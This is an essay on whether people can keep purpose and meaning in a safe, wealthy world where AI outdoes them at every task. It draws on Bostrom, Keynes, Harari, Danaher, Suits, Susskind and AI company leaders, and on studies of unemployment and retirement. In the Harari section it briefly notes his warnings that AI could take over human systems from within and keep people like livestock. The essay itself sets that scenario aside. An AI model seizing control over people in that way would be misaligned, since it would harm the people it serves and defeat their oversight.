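# Can humans find meaning and purpose once AI outperforms them at everything?

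## The question and the argument behind it

The question is about a future in which AI has turned out well. It is safe, everyone shares in the wealth it creates, and it does every task better than any human can, from surgery to songwriting to running a ministry. Would people in that world still have anything to aim at, and would their lives still mean anything?

Each of those suppositions is open to doubt, but granting them separates this question from two more familiar ones, whether AI is dangerous and whether its gains will go to a few. A driver who loses his job to a self-driving truck and cannot pay the rent has a problem that money could solve. The question here is what problem, if any, he would still have once he had the money.

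In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "safely and ethically" and then make good use of it. The result is what he calls a post-instrumental society, where no practical end requires human effort. This goes further than a post-scarcity society, which has plenty for everyone, or a post-work society, where machines also do the jobs.

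Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* describes two ways Bostrom thinks people could become superfluous. Shallow redundancy is the loss of jobs. A truck driver no longer has to drive, but he still has to exercise if he wants to be fit and study if he wants to learn Spanish. Under deep redundancy, he no longer has to do those things either. Bostrom imagines microscopic robots that condition the body during sleep and brain editing that installs new skills without study. Someone who used to run to keep his heart healthy would no longer have that reason to run.

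Bostrom considers the shallow problem "relatively superficial" and thinks a well-developed culture of leisure could deal with it, so most of the book concerns the deep one. Hammerton warns that many readers will wonder why they should care about anything so remote. Bostrom replies that extreme cases work as a "philosophical particle accelerator", breaking human values into their elements. This reply has some merit, because an ordinary job supplies income, usefulness, company and pride all at once, and it is hard to tell which a person would miss until they are separated.

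### From Keynes to the "useless class"

The worry about shallow redundancy is nearly a century old. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He thought the struggle for subsistence would be over, or nearly over, if there were no great wars or population growth. He was referring to the needs people feel regardless of what their neighbours have, and he allowed that the desire to outdo those neighbours might never be satisfied.

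Keynes reasoned that nature had shaped human impulses for the struggle to subsist, so winning that struggle would deprive mankind of "its traditional purpose". He expected something like a general nervous breakdown. His evidence was the rich of his own day, who already had leisure and, it seemed to him, had mostly used it badly. As a stopgap, he proposed sharing the remaining work widely, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, because most people would need to do some work to be contented.

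But in the same essay that raises the fear of people losing their purpose, Keynes also suggested that they had too much of it. He described the "purposive" man as caring more about the remote results of his actions than about the actions themselves. In Keynes's example, the man doesn't love his cat, only its kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. Keynes hoped that once scarcity ended, people could go back to valuing ends above means and enjoy things directly.

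The fifteen-hour week has not arrived. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) observed that even Germans work 30 to 32 hours a week, and that people have taken their extra leisure as longer retirement instead. But the failure of that forecast offers little reassurance about AI. According to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, mechanization never produced the mass unemployment people feared, because humans could always do something better than machines, but no law of nature that he sees guarantees this will continue.

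In *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from his book *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) bases his economic claim on the premise that organisms are algorithms shaped by natural selection. A calculation comes out the same whether the abacus is wood or plastic, so he sees no reason to think that living things can do anything, including art, that machines will never match. He argues that replacing people at work is even easier, because a modern job uses so few of a person's abilities. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to make spear points, find mushrooms and track a mammoth, whereas a robot taxi driver would only have to drive. The result might be a large new class without "any economic, political or even artistic value", whose members are unemployable as well as unemployed.

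Harari writes "might", and the premise that organisms are algorithms supports no stronger claim. It implies that machines could overtake people everywhere, but not when. He also cites a 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk from computers within twenty years. The estimate covers existing occupations and does not count the people who would find nothing else to do. Harari expects new professions to appear, but argues that algorithms may soon do those better too.

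The political claim is that people whom the economy does not need will also lose their power. Wealth might collect with a tiny elite that owns the algorithms, or even with the algorithms themselves if the law treated them as legal persons, as it does companies. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari applied this idea to the politics of 2016. The revolutionaries of the twentieth century were vital to the economy but lacked political power, whereas many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump, he suggested, still had their votes but feared they were losing their economic worth.

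Harari's more recent warnings are largely about control. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview on his later book *Nexus*, Harari and Gardels discuss AI as an "alien agent" and not a tool. In October 2026 he said that fascism is not the worst case because it "is still human", a line that heads The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). The same month, in Israelinfo's *Юваль Ной Харари*, he compared the place of people in a world of AI to that of livestock today. He has become, if anything, more cautious about work. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported in late November that he called the next decade unpredictable and advised against narrow skills such as coding, which supposes that some other skills will still be worth having. He does not withdraw the claim about a useless class in any of these sources. However, the scenario excludes dangers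 of AI such as machines that keep people like cattle.

It sets aside much of the political claim too, since it supposes that everyone shares the wealth. That leaves the question Harari raises near the end of the 2017 excerpt. Technology could probably feed and support people who do nothing, but what would keep them occupied and content? He suggests drugs and computer games, then asks what would be so sacred about people who spend their days that way. Here he moves from what people contribute to what their lives are worth, without giving the argument a pessimist needs for that step.

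### Purpose, meaning, happiness and achievement

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating several different goods as one. A purpose here means a reason for effort, something that will not come about unless the person acts. An achievement is a worthwhile result a person brings about through their own effort and skill. If a machine gives a chemist the cure she has been looking for, her patients are no worse off than if she had found it herself, but she has not achieved it, and she has lost a purpose.

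Meaning is harder to define. It is whatever makes a life significant or worthwhile, as distinct from pleasant or morally good. *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeats the standard example, Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience they like. A life inside it could be very happy, but hardly anyone thinks it likely to be meaningful. Meaning also differs from morality, since a person can add meaning to her life by making a scientific discovery or becoming an excellent dancer without becoming more virtuous. Most philosophers also agree that meaning comes in degrees.

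AI may well keep everybody happy. Given these distinctions, though, that doesn't answer the pessimist, who can accept it and still say that something is missing.

Subjectivists think that what makes a life meaningful depends on the person's own attitudes. Roughly, a life has meaning when someone pursues what they care about and gets it. The usual objection is that people can care about anything. On this account, a man who devoted himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, and succeeded, would have a meaningful life, and some subjectivists accept that he would. Objectivists reply that certain pursuits, such as helping people, seeking knowledge or making art, are worthwhile in themselves, and that a person can be wrong about which ones are.

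Susan Wolf's influential hybrid theory combines the two conditions: "Meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness." On Wolf's view, collecting a big ball of string adds no meaning to a life even if the collector loves doing it, and neither does good work that the worker doesn't care about. Thaddeus Metz is closer to pure objectivism. He thinks meaning comes from the exceptional use of a person's rational nature, and that enthusiasm can increase meaning but isn't necessary for it. On his view, a Mother Teresa who was bored by her charity work would still have a fairly meaningful life.

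The choice among these theories matters a great deal once machines do everything better. On a subjectivist theory, meaning is mostly safe as long as people keep caring about things they can attain, though someone who cares above all about being useful may lose it. On Wolf's theory, much depends on whether an activity stays worthwhile when nobody needs its product. Meaning is most at risk on Metz's theory. As Hammerton reports it, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value, and Bostrom concedes that life in deep utopia would lack this. He answers with a theory of his own, on which loving and appreciating the good can be enough. Like Metz, objectivists typically tie meaning to doing something, but a few philosophers have recently rejected that assumption and found some meaning in being loved, or even in rest.

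### The pessimist's argument

With the terms in place, the worry that runs from Keynes through Harari to Bostrom comes down to an argument in four steps:

1. If AI does everything better, nobody needs what humans do.
2. If nobody needs it, human effort achieves nothing worthwhile.
3. Without worthwhile effort, a life lacks meaning.
4. Without meaning, a life is not a good one.

If we also suppose that AI does everything better, it follows that nobody in this safe and wealthy world has a good life. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has to reject at least one step in the argument.

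The steps in the argument need different kinds of evidence. Whether people would still need one another's efforts is partly a factual question about what they want from, say, a nurse or a friend, and whether they would accept it from a machine. The move from "nobody needs it" to "it achieves nothing worthwhile" is a claim about value, and it looks doubtful given activities like mountaineering, which nobody needs but many people find worthwhile. The link between effort and meaning depends on the theories just described. The last step weighs meaning against everything else that can be good in a life. Because meaning comes in degrees, the pessimist can fall back on the weaker claim that such lives would be worse in one important respect, which is less alarming than the original conclusion but much harder to refute.

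### Could people become obsolete at all?

John Danaher, a philosopher at NUI Galway in Ireland, is one of two writers who question the scenario itself. In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, he points out that a thing is obsolete only relative to some goal or standard. The "human computers" who once did arithmetic for scientists and armies became obsolete because digital machines raised the standard beyond their reach, not because they lost their ability. This narrow kind of obsolescence has happened many times, but Danaher doubts that people could become obsolete in every area, and in his abstract he calls the idea incoherent.

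Danaher gives two reasons. First, people keep finding new purposes, so there is no fixed list for machines to complete. Second, people value some activities for the sake of doing them. Machines have long beaten everyone at chess, yet people still enter tournaments and work hard to improve. Danaher expects people to keep valuing friendship and family life in the same way.

The first reason is weak in this scenario because AI would be better at the new purposes too. The second reason is stronger, but it hardly challenges the first step of the pessimist's argument, because chess players do not show that anyone needs human chess moves. At most, they show that effort can be worthwhile when nobody needs its product, which is an objection to the second step.

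Danaher is also more guarded in the body of the paper than in the abstract, rating complete obsolescence "uncertain". An accident or illness can take away nearly all of a person's capacities, though technology is rarely the cause. A society committed to the work ethic may not create new outlets in time, leaving some people obsolete for all practical purposes. People can also fall behind others even in activities they value for their own sake. He thinks it quite possible, too, that people will come to believe they are useless when they are not, as many old people already do, and the argument that complete obsolescence is incoherent would be little comfort to them.

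Cowen questions the timing. In the July 2026 talk he predicted "a surfeit of meaning for quite a long time", because strong AI will force people to rebuild practically every institution, from think tanks and film studios to governments. Some people he knows at the AI company Anthropic expect this to take a year or two, and he thinks they are badly wrong. Distributing electricity properly across the United States took forty years. He expects AI to go faster, but people are slow and they are involved at every stage. Anyone who learns to use AI early gains an advantage, so people will work harder. Cowen says he is busier than ever, and at 64 he does not expect to see the leisure that AI is supposed to bring unless it greatly lengthens his life.

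Cowen's forecast is plausible for the next few decades, and it usefully corrects the picture of idle people learning the flute. But it doesn't address a world where AI outperforms humans at everything. He expects many jobs to keep requiring humans, so he denies that deep redundancy is close, though he allows that the flute-playing may come in "some very distant future". The meaning he describes is also mostly drama, high stakes and a full calendar. In the terms used above, these provide plenty of purpose but not necessarily meaning, because people can be very busy with things that aren't worth doing.

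One of Cowen's examples does bear on the argument. He expects AI to become better than people at debating where legitimate authority should lie, but he does not think people will let it settle the matter: "We're going to do it ourselves." If he is right, human effort would still be needed in at least one task that machines do better, because part of what people want is to have made the decision themselves.

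## Whether people must be needed: work, income and usefulness

The pessimist's argument begins with the claim that if AI does everything better, nobody needs what humans do. This is hard to dispute for clearing a blocked drain, because the householder wants it cleared and doesn't care who does it. Cowen's example of political authority is different because people care who makes the decision.

*What Will Remain for People to Do* argues that some paid work could survive even if AI did every useful task more productively. People may prefer a human's work, or want a human to make moral judgments, for example in criminal sentencing. The paper also appeals to comparative advantage: a worker who is worse at everything can still be worth hiring for the tasks where her disadvantage is smallest, because that frees the better worker for other things.

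Comparative advantage gives people little assurance of work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if AIs are thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny costs of dealing with humans could make it not worthwhile to trade with them. He also doubts that a preference for human contact will save many jobs. When his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found that Anthropic's model Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her. But Amodei is asking whether a preference for humans could keep nearly everyone employed. The first step of the pessimist's argument is about whether people are needed, and much of what people need from one another has never been paid work.

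### The child and the more patient machine

Bostrom suggests that a loving parent would hand over child-rearing to a machine that never lost its temper and explained fractions for the fifteenth time as cheerfully as the first. This matters because raising children seems to be the safest example of a way people are needed. His suggestion is hard to dismiss, because loving a child largely means wanting her life to go well. A father who insisted on raising his daughter himself, and did it worse, might be putting his own wish to be needed ahead of her.

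The reply is that a child may want her own parent rather than the best carer. A girl who has fallen off her bicycle wants her father, and someone better at comforting her could not replace him, just as a better conversationalist could not replace an old friend. If that is right, she needs something from him that no machine can provide, however much machines improve.

Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, think it unlikely that people will stop rearing children or making friends because of AI. One of their reasons is that an AI probably won't understand how good Italian food is or how painful a breakup can be. More capable AI could undermine that reason, but the reply about the father would hold even if the machine understood everything.

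It has limits, though. A newborn has no preference for a particular parent, and a child raised from birth by a machine might want the machine. Children also want many things that are bad for them, so their preference for a parent could be outweighed if they turned out much better with a machine. And a parent can hand over much of the work, such as doing laundry and teaching fractions, and still be the person the child runs to. The first step of the pessimist's argument is therefore false as a general claim, but the role left to parents is narrower than parenthood as people know it. This is also less help to someone with no children and few friends, for whom a job may be the main way of mattering to anyone.

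### What the AI company leaders expect

The people building these systems have given several answers, which differ more than one might think. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2026), jokes that Sam Altman of OpenAI sounds so much like Amodei that ChatGPT could have written the text. Both imagine how people in the past would judge a later way of life, but they do so for different purposes. Amodei imagines hunter-gatherers who would have found a life without hunting meaningless, and Altman imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who would think many modern jobs were fake.

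In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman expects people to find new roles because he thinks they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. He hopes that the jobs of the distant future will look "very fake" to us, and has no doubt that they will feel important and satisfying to the people doing them. He has not always been so confident. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* reports that he warned of "a new idle class" in 2014 and, in 2021, expected the price of many kinds of labour to fall toward zero. By June 2026, he and Jakub Pachocki were writing in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* that they did not want to automate everything, because it "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

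The comparison with the farmer is weaker than it looks. The farmer might think a radiologist just stares at pictures, but he would be wrong, because radiologists find real tumours. The comparison helps Altman only if future jobs also do something for somebody, rather than just feel important. If machines do everything better, those jobs can mainly offer another person's attention. So Altman is in effect betting that the child's preference for her father extends, in a weaker form, to strangers.

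Amodei thinks comparative advantage will protect workers for a while, but that AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that this protection ends. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that meaning comes mostly from relationships, not from economic labour. He says that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to bother them. He will happily spend a day trying to get faster at biking up a mountain, though others are much better at it.

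This argument is sensible about hobbies but less convincing about work. People still need an average plumber because better plumbers can't be in every kitchen at once. They may not need her if a better machine can be copied for every kitchen. Amodei partly concedes this when he allows that people today can still contribute without being the best, and may find meaning in that. In the 2026 essay, he writes that society must "simply" break the link between economic value and self-worth. The suggestion that this is simple is less plausible than his added warning that there is always a risk of handling the change badly.

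Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the least reassuring of the three. On a Davos panel with Amodei, he called what follows human-level AI "uncharted territory", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Stellar Moments' summary of the discussion reports him saying that sharing out the wealth may be easier than replacing the purpose people get from work. Amodei took the opposite view in his 2024 essay. Hassabis pointed to extreme sports and art as things people already do for no economic reason. But in a Bloomberg interview, also summarised by Stellar Moments, he said the world would need "some new great philosophers". In a July 2026 post that Reece (2026) quotes, he was still asking "what will meaning and purpose be".

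Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an abundance of jobs* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as unable to understand why anyone who expects AI to end most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future", which is a fair question for his rivals. He predicts careers such as "world builder" and "personal biologist". All of these men have a commercial interest in making the future sound bearable, and they argue mostly from analogy and personal experience.

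### Roles that exist to make people feel useful

If new roles don't appear, a government could protect the old ones, but Cordasco and Véliz argue that this policy would not achieve its own aim.

They define self-esteem as taking pride in one's attainments or advantages, and they describe four ways in which work supports it. A janitor can be proud of providing for his family. The narrator of Elena Ferrante's novel *The Story of a New Name* wants recognition and has worked for years largely to impress her friend Lila. Sherlock Holmes enjoys using abilities that hardly anyone else has. A doctor is proud of the lives she saves. A basic income undermines the janitor's pride, because his family will eat whether or not he works, and a machine that diagnoses better than she does undermines the doctor's. Holmes is the safest because he can still enjoy puzzles, but he can no longer think himself uniquely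 suited to solving them.

If the state kept machines out of these jobs, the janitor would still mop the floor and earn a wage, but he would know that a machine would do it better and that the state could support his family anyway. Cordasco and Véliz think he would come to see the job as a favour, and that this could be humiliating. If the radiologist really cares about catching cancers early, she may even feel obliged to lobby for the machine that would put her out of work.

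She could persuade herself that the machine is less accurate than people say, or that patients would never trust it. Cordasco and Véliz reply that self-esteem is valuable in itself only when it rests on beliefs that track the truth. They argue that choosing a policy because it will encourage such comforting errors is rather like choosing Nozick's experience machine.

The argument is convincing about the radiologist but less so about the janitor, where it relies on intuition. Plenty of people already hold jobs that exist because of a policy, such as subsidised farmers and musicians in state-funded orchestras, and many of them seem proud of their work. A violinist can correctly believe that the public wants to hear people play. So a job that depends on policy can support self-esteem if it exists for some reason other than the worker's self-esteem. A state that employed janitors only to make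 them feel useful could not honestly give them such a reason.

Losing her job might still be a real loss to the radiologist. Lederman believes that service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself and makes the helper's own life go better. But he denies that its disappearance would be a loss overall. These needs include things like disease, and he sees a kind of narcissism in regretting their end because it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero". He also thinks pessimists forget how bad most work is. One of his examples is Luo Huazhang, a factory worker in Sichuan who quit, cycled to Tibet and back, and wrote a viral post in 2021 called "Lying Flat is Justice".

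Lederman is surely right that nobody should want cancer to continue for the sake of radiologists. But people can be glad that a need has gone and still do badly without it, and whether they would is partly an empirical question.

### What happens to people without work

The classic evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) summarises what Marie Jahoda and her colleagues observed there. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and stopped going to cultural events. Men without work also walked more slowly.

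The closure took away wages, routine and company all at once, nobody had chosen it, and it happened in a society that expected men to have jobs, so it is an imperfect preview of the useless class. Income is the easiest of these factors to separate out. Susskind, an economist, reports that many studies have linked unemployment to a collapse in life satisfaction, and that the fall remains substantial after researchers allow for lost income. He adds that many formal studies in this field rely on unrepresentative samples or read too much into correlations.

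Retirement helps to separate the effect of the social norm that people should work from the other effects of being out of work. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb used a long-running German survey and found that unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Their days need not have changed much, since they had no job before or after, but their status changed because pensioners aren't expected to look for work. In the United States, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) similarly found that retirement increased people's sense of purpose, especially among poorer people leaving jobs they disliked.

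These results count against the view that being unneeded is itself the harm, since retirement does not make a person any more needed. Shame at breaking a norm fits the German finding better. The comparison isn't perfect, because retirement also ends the strain of job-hunting. More importantly, most pensioners can feel that they have done their share, which someone born into Bostrom's post-instrumental society never could.

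Lotteries and cash trials change income while leaving people free to keep their jobs. In Sweden, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing, and found the winners more satisfied with their lives for over a decade. A related study by Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners cut back their earnings only modestly. In a trial by the American organisation OpenResearch, low-income adults who received $1,000 a month for three years worked slightly less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. Money without conditions evidently does not make most people stop working or stop coping. But the monthly payments were temporary and too small to replace a decent wage, and both lottery winners and trial participants could still be useful if they wished.

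None of this research observes a society in which nobody is needed. A Swede who wins the lottery can still volunteer at a hospital that is short of staff. Susskind makes a similar point about the whole literature, which comes from societies built around work and may be a poor guide to one in which most adults do none. If everyone were out of work, being unemployed might no longer break a social norm, but there would also be no understaffed hospitals to help. The caution therefore applies to hopeful findings as much as to those from Marienthal.

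### A basic income or a guaranteed job

Susskind separates the economic problem of how people would get an income from the problem of where they would find meaning. A universal basic income pays everyone without conditions, while a job guarantee has the state employ anyone who wants work. Either can provide an income, so the political choice between them depends largely on whether work supplies something that money and free time cannot.

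Writers on the post-work left doubt that people need work to find meaning. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, in *Inventing the Future* (2015), call for full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and an end to the work ethic. Aaron Bastani, in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), shares their hopes for automation but prefers free public services to cash. All three see freeing people from work as the purpose of automation. Danaher also finds good reasons to embrace a life without work in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), though he worries that the same technology could make life less meaningful.

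Susskind partly supports them. The high standing of work is fairly recent, and he cites Aristotle's view that citizens should not live as artisans or tradesmen because such a life is ignoble. Modern workers also don't seem especially attached to their jobs. In a survey of adults in seventeen advanced economies, 25 per cent mentioned their occupation or career when asked what gave their lives meaning. In the United States, almost 70 per cent of workers are "not engaged" or "actively disengaged", and in Britain almost 40 per cent think their job makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Susskind concludes that work is one way to find meaning but certainly not a necessary one.

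The surveys only partly support that conclusion. A mill worker may find his job boring and still be devastated when the mill closes, because he depended on the routine and standing the job gave him. But there is other evidence for the conclusion, since many people already find meaning in raising children, caring for relatives and volunteering without being paid.

Supporters of guaranteed jobs doubt that this would be enough. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Susskind quotes, thinks that without meaningful employment most people would lack a "viable social purpose", however much money the state gave them. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, fear that a basic income would leave a "meaning vacuum". They compared 417 occupations and found that, by 2013 estimates, the jobs most open to automation tended to be less satisfying and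 meaningful. With 2023 estimates, which account for generative AI, this pattern weakens or even reverses, and teachers and therapists are now among those exposed. The researchers would use the gains from AI to pay for work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support and restoring the environment.

This guarantee has merit as a policy for the coming decades. Those jobs need doing, so people who hold them would have a better reason for pride than Cordasco and Véliz's janitor. But if machines later give better therapy and restore wetlands faster, the guarantee would pay people for work nobody needed them to do, unless clients or communities still wanted a human to do it. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest reserving enjoyable work for people, but the objection to roles preserved by policy applies here too. Their other suggestion is that people base their identity on something other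 than paid work, following the example of retirees, who turn to community, care and learning.

That second suggestion fits the evidence better in a world of deep redundancy. If much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to do what everyone expects of an adult, then that expectation has to change, and giving every adult a job would tend to preserve it. A basic income leaves room for other expectations to form, although it will not create them.

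## Whether effort has a point when a machine would do better

Mountaineering counts against the second step of the pessimist's argument, that effort nobody needs achieves nothing worthwhile. But today's climbers live in a world where plenty of other effort is useful, so a pessimist can fairly ask whether pursuits like climbing would be enough if they were all that was left. The answer depends on what a person loses when a machine takes over, which may be more for a taxi driver than for a climber.

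### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, name four considerations that determine how far a result counts as someone's achievement. The first is the value of the result, which must at least not be bad. The second is the person's part in causing it, which is why winning the lottery is not an achievement. The third is the effort, time or training the person put in, and the fourth is whether the person acted voluntarily. Danaher and Nyholm weigh these together, so someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something.

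Danaher and Nyholm give the example of an Uber driver. A traditional taxi driver has to find passengers and plan the route. The app does both for the Uber driver and also handles the payment, so each trip requires less skill and attention. She also contributes less to the trip's success, and following directions is a less valuable contribution than planning the route. Only the voluntariness of her work stays largely the same. She may drive longer hours to earn a decent wage, but Danaher and Nyholm argue that extra effort on a less valuable task does not make up for the loss. If the car later drives itself, she has no part in the trip. The passenger still gets home, but no human can take the credit, which they call an achievement gap.

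Building or supervising the machines instead is a doubtful way for people to earn credit. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, developed its strategies largely by itself, and some of them surprised its designers. Danaher and Nyholm therefore do not credit the designers with its winning moves.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that automation may create some opportunities for achievement at work while removing others, and that Danaher and Nyholm never show that it removes more than it creates. He also finds delivery driving and warehouse picking odd examples of work where achievement is under threat. He thinks the problem with taking orders from an algorithm is a loss of autonomy.

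This is a good objection for the next few decades. Someone who could never have raised the money for a film may soon make one with AI, and it could be a greater achievement than anything she did in her old job. But once AI does everything better, machines will outdo people at the new tasks too, which makes the missing premise much easier to supply. Scripter's objection then gives little reason for optimism about paid work. Both papers mostly leave out achievement outside paid work.

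### Existential unemployment

*All Play and No Work?* (2025) argues that people would have less incentive to do work they value for its own sake, such as scientific research, philosophy and art, if AI could do it more efficiently. The result might be "a great deskilling of humanity". The mere existence of such systems would also undermine the meaning and value of the work for those who carried on. The paper calls this existential unemployment and considers it harder to solve than the loss of jobs valued only for their usefulness. It concludes that this gives us a reason to slow AI down, though other reasons could outweigh it.

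A machine might spoil a biologist's research even if she never switches it on. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) argues that the core value of work is achievement, and he fears that work a machine could do as well will seem pointless. If the biologist could get her answer by asking a machine, she would no longer need to spend five years in the laboratory to find it, though she could still choose to. She shouldn't make that choice when patients are waiting for the answer.

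If nobody is waiting for a scientist's results, say because she studies how a beetle finds its way home, her work is more like doing a crossword with the solution printed on the back page. That seems less bad than the paper suggests, since doing a crossword isn't a waste of time. But she could no longer think she was adding to what the world knows. For many scientists that would be a serious loss, even if Lederman is right that discoveries matter for what they bring about rather than for who makes them first.

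Machines probably threaten the point of human effort less in art than in science. Someone who reads a widow's poems about her husband may want to know what she felt, and they could not learn that from a machine's better poems. Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter report in *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life* (2023) that Danaher also finds it less clear how technology would cut people off from creating beauty than from discovering truths or doing good.

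Existential unemployment is a weak reason to slow AI down in the fields where results matter most. Delaying AI by a year would give a cancer researcher another year of needed work, but her patients would wait a year longer for better treatment. Existential unemployment is a stronger reason in philosophy and the arts, though it would be hard to slow AI only in those fields.

### Merging with the machines

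People might not fall behind AI. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts that microscopic robots will connect human brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. If he is right, the biologist could keep making discoveries that other people need.

Danaher once favoured this solution, which he calls the cyborg utopia in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), but he came to doubt it. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) gives two reasons. The technology may arrive too late or never, and if it did work, it might pull people back into the employment he wants them to escape. The second reason will persuade only readers who share his low opinion of employment. The first is more serious, although Kurzweil could turn out to be right about the technology's timing and feasibility.

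Even then, the achievement gap might reappear between the biologist and her own implant. Suppose the implant designs a drug and the idea comes to her as if she had thought of it. Danaher and Nyholm's conditions still require her to have contributed something, and it is hard to say what she added if a machine alone would have been faster. She could reply that the implant is now part of her, just as her education is. But her education took effort, and keeping up with AI may change her so much that she has little in common with the person who worried about being left behind.

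### The Grasshopper's utopia

Another reply is to stop trying to keep up and choose difficulty for its own sake. It comes from *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue by Bernard Suits whose hero is the idle insect of Aesop's fable. Suits defines a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and his definition has three main elements. The first is a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, which in golf is getting a ball into a hole. The second is a set of rules that forbid the most efficient means, so a golfer may not carry the ball over and drop it in. The third is that the players accept these rules because they make the game possible. A prisoner who digs a tunnel with a spoon isn't playing a game, because he would gladly use a shovel.

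On this definition, the biologist with the beetle is playing a game once a machine can supply the answer, because she chooses to face obstacles that are no longer necessary. Suits anticipated this in the Grasshopper's utopia, where machines provide everything and science has answered its questions. A man who loves building houses can still build one by hand there, but he too is playing a game. The Grasshopper thinks playing games is what people would do if there were nothing they had to do, and is therefore the ideal of existence.

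Near the end of the book, Suits imagines the downfall of his utopia. He fears that most people will not find life worth living unless they believe they are useful. So they persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than those the computers produce, and that old scientific problems need solving again. They outlaw the computers, and eventually nobody remembers that carpentry and science had become games. Cordasco and Véliz see the same temptation in a radiologist who tells herself that the machine is less accurate than people say. Suits's worry complicates the cheerful reading of him in the University of Georgia's *New book links philosophy of play to AI questions* (2026), according to which people seek out unnecessary challenges because those challenges create meaning.

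Danaher thinks people could accept the truth and still flourish. His "virtual utopia" is a life of games, family and friends, in which machines pursue knowledge and relieve suffering. He calls it "virtual" because the stakes are low, though the skills, friendships and disappointments are real. A chess club would qualify, with no headsets required. He also adds triviality to Suits's definition of a game, since winning need not make the world any better.

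Danaher's best argument is about craft. A master chess player or cabinetmaker devotes years to doing something well, and he thinks this devotion is an important kind of human flourishing. Money tends to corrupt it, for instance by pushing the cabinetmaker towards mass production. In a world of games, she could work as carefully as she liked. Danaher draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues exist only within particular activities, so a person can be courageous as a soldier or a footballer, but not in general.

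The argument works better for chess than for cabinetmaking. Part of a cabinetmaker's skill is making something that suits the person who will use it, and she may care about that person as much as about the joints. If a machine-made cabinet would serve the customer better, her craft has lost one of its standards as well as its commercial pressures.

Danaher's own work with Nyholm raises a further difficulty. They say that nobody can earn more praise just by making a task arbitrarily harder, which golf seems to do. But the difficulty in a game isn't arbitrary in this sense, because it is part of what the player wants to achieve. A climber wants to have climbed the mountain, which she can't do by taking a helicopter. Danaher and Nyholm also count Lee Sedol's 18 world titles as achievements because winning them displayed excellences worthy of praise, even though they consider the titles themselves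 neither good nor bad. On their account, games can provide achievement, but less of it than equally hard work with a valuable result.

*All Play and No Work?* rejects the virtual utopia's retreat into games. Cea and colleagues compare this utopia with *buen vivir*, or "good living", a philosophy rooted in Latin American indigenous cultures that treats people, community and nature as interdependent. They argue that the virtual utopia would add to environmental damage, make relationships depend on technology and cut people off further from nature. These objections are convincing against a life spent in simulated worlds, but much weaker against a hiking club, which Danaher's definition also allows.

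The triviality of games is a bigger problem for Danaher. Wolf's theory of meaning, which he and Nyholm follow, requires an activity to be worthwhile as well as absorbing, and it is unclear how a life spent on games he admits are trivial could meet that standard. Danaher answers that the human good has many parts and that lives that combine them differently are hard to rank. He adds that people may be obliged to step aside if machines do important things better, as human drivers should if self-driving cars are safer. Both points are reasonable, but the second only shows that the loss would be worth accepting. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would also rather improve life's challenges than abolish them, wants more from them than Danaher's games can offer.

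### Chess and Go after the machines

Chess offers the most encouraging evidence. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) reports that the site's membership grew from 100 million in December 2022 to 250 million in early 2026. Membership includes people who signed up and never came back, but Axios' *Chess is young and hip now* reports that the site's active players in the United States also increased, from 4 million to 6.4 million in the year to 1 June.

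Axios attributes the boom to the pandemic, the television series *The Queen's Gambit* and popular streamers, so little of it is due to AI. It shows only that a machine's superiority doesn't have to put people off. Most of these players, like Amodei on his bike, were never going to be the best, and being overtaken matters far more to someone at the top.

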